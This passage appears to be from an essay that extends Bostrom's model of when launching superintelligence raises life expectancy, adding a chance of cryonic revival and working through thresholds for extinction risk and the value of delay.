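In August 2026 an advocate of brain preservation replied that the case for haste depends on death being final. If people who die during a delay could be preserved and revived later, the world could take longer over safety. The advocate added that anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing should also expect it to be good at restoring a well-preserved brain.

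In Bostrom's simple model, give everyone a chance p of revival to the same 1,400-year life if superintelligence is never launched. Launching it now then raises life expectancy only if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40 + p × 1,400

With p = 25%, the right-hand side is 390 years and the threshold falls from 97% to about 72%. Each percentage point added to p lowers the threshold by one point.

| Chance of revival | Highest extinction risk that still raises life expectancy |
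|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 2% | 95% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 47% |

The reply is right in principle, but 25% is too high for most people. It is close to the physicians' median, which assumed near-perfect preservation and left out everything that could go wrong later. Hardly anyone has access to preservation. About 170,000 people die every day, and only about 650 people are now in storage, fewer than die in six minutes. The calculation also assumes that someone could revive these patients without the superintelligence that the world has decided never to build.

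That last problem disappears if the choice is whether to wait another year. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of going safely, and one person in 40 dies each year. If we ignore the value of the years before launch, waiting is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.80 × 1/40, or two percentage points. If preservation allowed a quarter of those who died to be revived later, the loss from waiting would fall by only a quarter, and waiting would still have to raise that chance by more than 1.5 points.

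Cryonics would most help the people with the strongest reason to want superintelligence soon. Bostrom points out that these are the old and sick, who may not survive a delay. A healthy 30-year-old can probably wait ten years without being preserved, but many 85-year-olds can't.
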